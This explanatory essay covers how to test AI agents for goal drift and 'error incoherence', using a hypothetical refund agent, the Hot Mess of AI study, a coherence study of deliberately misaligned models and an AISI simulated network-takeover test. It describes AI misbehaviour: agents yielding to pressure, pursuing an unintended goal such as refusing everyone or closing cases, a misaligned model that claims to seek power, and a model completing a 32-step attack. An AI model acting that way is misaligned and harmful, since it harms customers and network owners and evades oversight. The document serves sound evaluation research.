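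### Telling drift from justified change

If the shop extends its return limit from 30 to 60 days, the refund agent should start refunding orders it refused the day before. A measure that counts every change in behaviour as drift would penalise the agent for this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) observes that long-running agents need to adapt their subgoals, and that testers have no agreed criterion for distinguishing such adaptation from drift.

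Stability under pressure does not prove that an agent is following its instructions. In their goal reversal test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the agent's instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, even though both had resisted drift in the basic test. Their earlier stability may have come partly from repeating past behaviour rather than from following instructions. But the researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change, so these models may not have detected it.

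A tester can separate the two by deciding beforehand who may change the agent's goal and which facts should affect its decisions. The refund agent could handle twenty ordinary requests, then receive one of four continuations, and then an order from day 45. The table shows how often three invented versions of the agent might refund that order in 100 sessions.

| Version | Nothing new | Customers plead for exceptions | The shop extends the limit to 60 days | The courier corrects the delivery to day 20 |
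|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 3 | 5 | 94 | 95 |
| Gives in to pressure | 3 | 61 | 95 | 95 |
| Repeats earlier decisions | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8 |

Customers have no authority over the shop's rules, so the rise from 3 to 61 refunds is drift. An agent is too rigid if it ignores the shop, which has that authority, or the courier's correction, which is new evidence. Without the last two columns, the version that merely repeats itself would look as stable as the one that follows the rules.

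The tester should also record how many requests pass before the agent adjusts. The review of military systems reports that agents with high success rates can still be slow to adapt when a user's objective changes mid-conversation.

When the correct decision is unclear, the tester can compare the agent with a fresh copy. The copy receives the current rules, the current order record and any other relevant information from the session, but none of the earlier conversations. If the two disagree more often than two fresh copies do, something irrelevant in the session has affected the agent. The comparison can't detect mistakes that both make, such as misreading the rules in the same way.

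## Separating random failure from a consistently wrong goal

An agent may misread a rule the same way on every run, in which case neither a rerun nor a fresh copy will reveal the mistake. Another agent may be wrong just as often, but in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a model's error is of each kind in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They want to predict whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

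### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of a predictor into bias, which is constant, and variance, which is not. They usually estimate the two by training a model many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead run one finished model many times on the same question. Bias is then the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average:

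error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The arithmetic is easiest with squared error. Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is right. We can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0). If ten runs give A three times, B four times and C three times, the average answer is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Then

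bias² = (1 − 0.3)² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.74

variance = 1 − (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.66

and the error incoherence is 0.66/1.40 = 0.47. The next table compares this with two other sets of ten runs.

| Answers in ten runs | Error rate | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three right, four B, three C | 70% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
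| Nine right, one wrong | 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The most accurate model has the highest error incoherence, because the measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. When a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p, bias² is 2(1 − p)² and variance is 2p(1 − p), so error incoherence is p. If a refund agent improved from 50% to 90% correct on such a case, its error incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Reports of error incoherence should therefore include the error rate.

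For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. If every question has two possible answers, the result is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake would disappear on a rerun. It is 0 for an agent that always gets the same quarter of the questions wrong and 0.75 for one that gets each question wrong a quarter of the time.

Their main multiple-choice results use a different loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of probabilities. They asked the commercial models to give a probability for each option. If a model gives only a letter, the other options have probability zero, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers replace it with about 10^−12. The error incoherence of a question is then very close to the number of runs that differ from the most common answer, divided by the number of wrong runs. In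 the example with three right answers, it is 6/7, or 0.86, instead of 0.47, and three of the six runs that differ from the most common answer are right. With nine right answers, it is 1. Hägele and colleagues report that both losses show the same trends, but a single value is hard to interpret without knowing which loss was used.

### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, and Qwen3 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, all released earlier that year. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), repaired software in SWE-bench, and answered questions about topics such as being disconnected. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which unit tests each repair passed and used squared error, so the error incoherence of a single test is the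 share of runs that pass it.

Each question had at least 30 runs. For GPQA and MMLU, these were three runs with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The measured variance therefore combines poor repeatability with poor invariance, and would probably have been lower with identical prompts.

The most robust finding by Hägele and colleagues is that, in every setting, error incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer and on tasks where they took more actions. On GPQA, small and large Qwen3 models had nearly the same error incoherence at each reasoning length, although the large ones were more accurate.

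Size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits this evidence better than the claim that smarter models are more incoherent.

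Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves downhill in steps of fixed length towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. Each model wrote out its steps digit by digit and took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

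That conclusion is open to doubt because the models ran at temperature zero, so the variance seems to come from the different starting points rather than from randomness in the model. Suppose a model that should reach 0 always stops halfway. It ends at +2 when it starts from +4, and at −2 when it starts from −4. The average endpoint is 0, so the bias is 0 and the error incoherence is 1, even though each failure is perfectly predictable.

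Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts. In the example with three right answers, averaging ten runs at a time would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and the error incoherence from 0.47 to 0.08, but bias² would still be 0.74 and the average would still favour B. Averaging also cannot correct actions that have already been taken, such as payments that have left a shop's account.

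### Does long reasoning cause the scatter?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the link between reasoning length and incoherence may only show that hard questions produce scattered mistakes. To address this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs for each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had much higher error incoherence.

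This is possible because the same number of wrong answers can be spread over more or fewer options. If 15 short runs give the right answer five times and the wrong answer B ten times, their error incoherence is 0.33 under squared error. If 15 long runs give the right answer five times, B five times and another wrong answer, C, five times, their error incoherence is 0.50.

Critics replied that the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support any of them, which would be a property of the questions rather than of the model answering them. Being unsure on a particular run could also make a model both reason for longer and answer more erratically.

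To find out whether reasoning length itself affects error incoherence, a researcher has to set the length. The study came closest to this by varying reasoning budgets, a setting that lets a model think for more or less time. Larger budgets slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer without a change in budget. This is some evidence that length is mostly a sign of difficulty or doubt. A tester can still use it as a warning. If the refund agent reasons about one kettle request for far longer than usual, the shop has a reason to send that case to an employee.

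### Two meanings of "incoherent"

The idea behind these experiments comes from a survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also worked on the 2026 study. He conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and recruited 14 scientists he knew for the survey. Some listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models. Others ranked the entities by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by how well the pursuit of a single, consistent goal explains their behaviour. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

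Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He suggests that people may underrate the coherence of clever creatures because they don't understand them. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone, even if we understand fewer of its actions. If so, the survey would measure how simple a creature's behaviour is to describe. A thermostat would score very well, and so would the machine with a stored reply for everything.

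Critics of the 2026 paper *The Hot Mess of AI* objected that error incoherence has little to do with incoherent reasoning in the ordinary sense, since a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. The researchers partly agreed. The conference abstract uses the word "incoherence", while the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". One researcher acknowledged that the original term had caused confusion because it also suggests how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run fit together.

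The new name does not settle whether bias reveals a wrong goal. The next table shows four hypothetical refund agents. Every customer they serve qualifies for a refund, and each agent refuses 10% of its customers overall.

| Agent | What goes wrong | Error incoherence | Wrong refusals in a session of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads dates | Always refuses the same 10% of cases, because of how their dates are written | 0 | About 4 |
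| Saves money | Always refuses the largest 10% of claims | 0 | About 4 |
| Slips | Refuses any request with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | About 4 |
| Changes its goal | In one session out of ten, sets out to refuse everyone | 0.9 | 0 or 40 |

The agent that misreads dates and the agent that saves money both score 0, but only the first has the right goal. A tester could separate them by writing the dates in words or changing the amounts, and seeing which change restores the refunds. The difference between the agents that score 0.9 matters even more, because one makes isolated slips while the other consistently pursues a bad goal for an entire session. The tester cannot detect this by comparing runs of a single request, and has to check whether errors cluster within sessions.

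Hägele and colleagues write that failures on complex tasks will probably "not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". Variation between runs supports this only if "stable" means stable across runs. An agent that picks a random goal at the start of each run would produce the same variance as one that never has a goal.

### Ambiguity, indifference and newer models

A model can also vary its answers for good reasons. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points to ambiguity and indifference. If the shop's rules allow returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the count starts at purchase or delivery, the refund agent may interpret them differently from one run to the next. If the rules allow either a card refund or a bank transfer, the agent may have no preference between them. In one experiment the paper describes, GPT-4o had to choose between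 saving people from one country or another. When another team added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

They therefore wrote 175 short questions that leave little room for either explanation. One asks whether someone who has had four beers in two hours may drive home. Each model answered every question 20 times, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the groups,

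H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If one answer contradicts the other 19, H is about 0.20, and an even split between two positions gives 0.69.

The 16 ordinary chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06. Depending on the model, they took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. This shows that recent models seldom contradict themselves on clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers. These results do not test the finding about long tasks, because the questions were short, the models had no tools, and the researchers had switched off reasoning in most of the models that offer it. The score also does not measure whether answers are right, so a model that always gave the same dangerous advice would get a perfect 0.

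Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the 2026 study's raw data. Most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size to the one the study emphasises. This would be expected if larger models more often give the same answer when a question is repeated, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes are occasional.

The most striking results concern models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave so that they could study misaligned AI in the laboratory. One model, trained on examples of insecure computer code, scored 0.89, equivalent to holding about 2.4 incompatible positions on each question. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. When asked about unintended goals, it sometimes said it sought power and sometimes said it broke rules to make the world better. Researchers usually report how often such models give harmful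 answers, but a rate of 40%, for example, could come from one stable bad character or from switching between several. This model's score on a mathematics test had also fallen by 16 percentage points, so some of its contradictions may reflect general damage. However, other models in the group had lost no measurable ability and still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models did.

### What uneven results say about risk

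Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an important exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. If a shop rewarded its refund agent for closing cases, a more capable agent would close them more reliably, whether or not customers got their money. All their benchmarks have clear right answers, so the experiments don't test this danger.

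Critics also asked why high error incoherence should reassure anyone when the errors are tiny. With a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001, error incoherence is 0.999, but the model almost always does what it aims to do. One of the researchers answered that this would still be better because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary across copies and over time. This is a fair point about plans that need many runs to work together, but it is less reassuring when a single run can do serious harm.

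A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much a single run can achieve. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

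If we score each attempt only as complete or incomplete, the model's outcomes are very inconsistent, since two attempts would agree just 58% of the time. But the model is very unlikely to complete 32 dependent steps by accident, and the failed attempts got more than halfway on average. Small lapses are enough to explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a 96.3% chance per step would produce a full attack in 30% of attempts. This is only a rough estimate of each step's reliability, because the steps surely differ in difficulty and the model can retry some of them.

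The seven failures do not show that the model stopped pursuing its goal. It may have lacked a skill, or it may have run out of tokens, since its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million. Determining the cause would require the logs of the failed attempts. The Institute had also told the model to carry out the attack, so the result is evidence that the model can keep pursuing an assigned goal, but not evidence of what it would pursue unprompted.

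AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If attempts are scored only on completion, using squared error, the error incoherence rises from 0.3 for the earlier version to 0.6 for the newer one. By that measure the newer version's failures are more random, but it is also twice as likely to take over the network.

Who suffers from a failed run determines how reassuring the variation between runs is. An agent that completes only 30% of a shop's refunds is useless to the shop. But an attacker who can run the earlier version ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and cause the next one to fail. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute does not claim that the model could break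 into a well-defended system.
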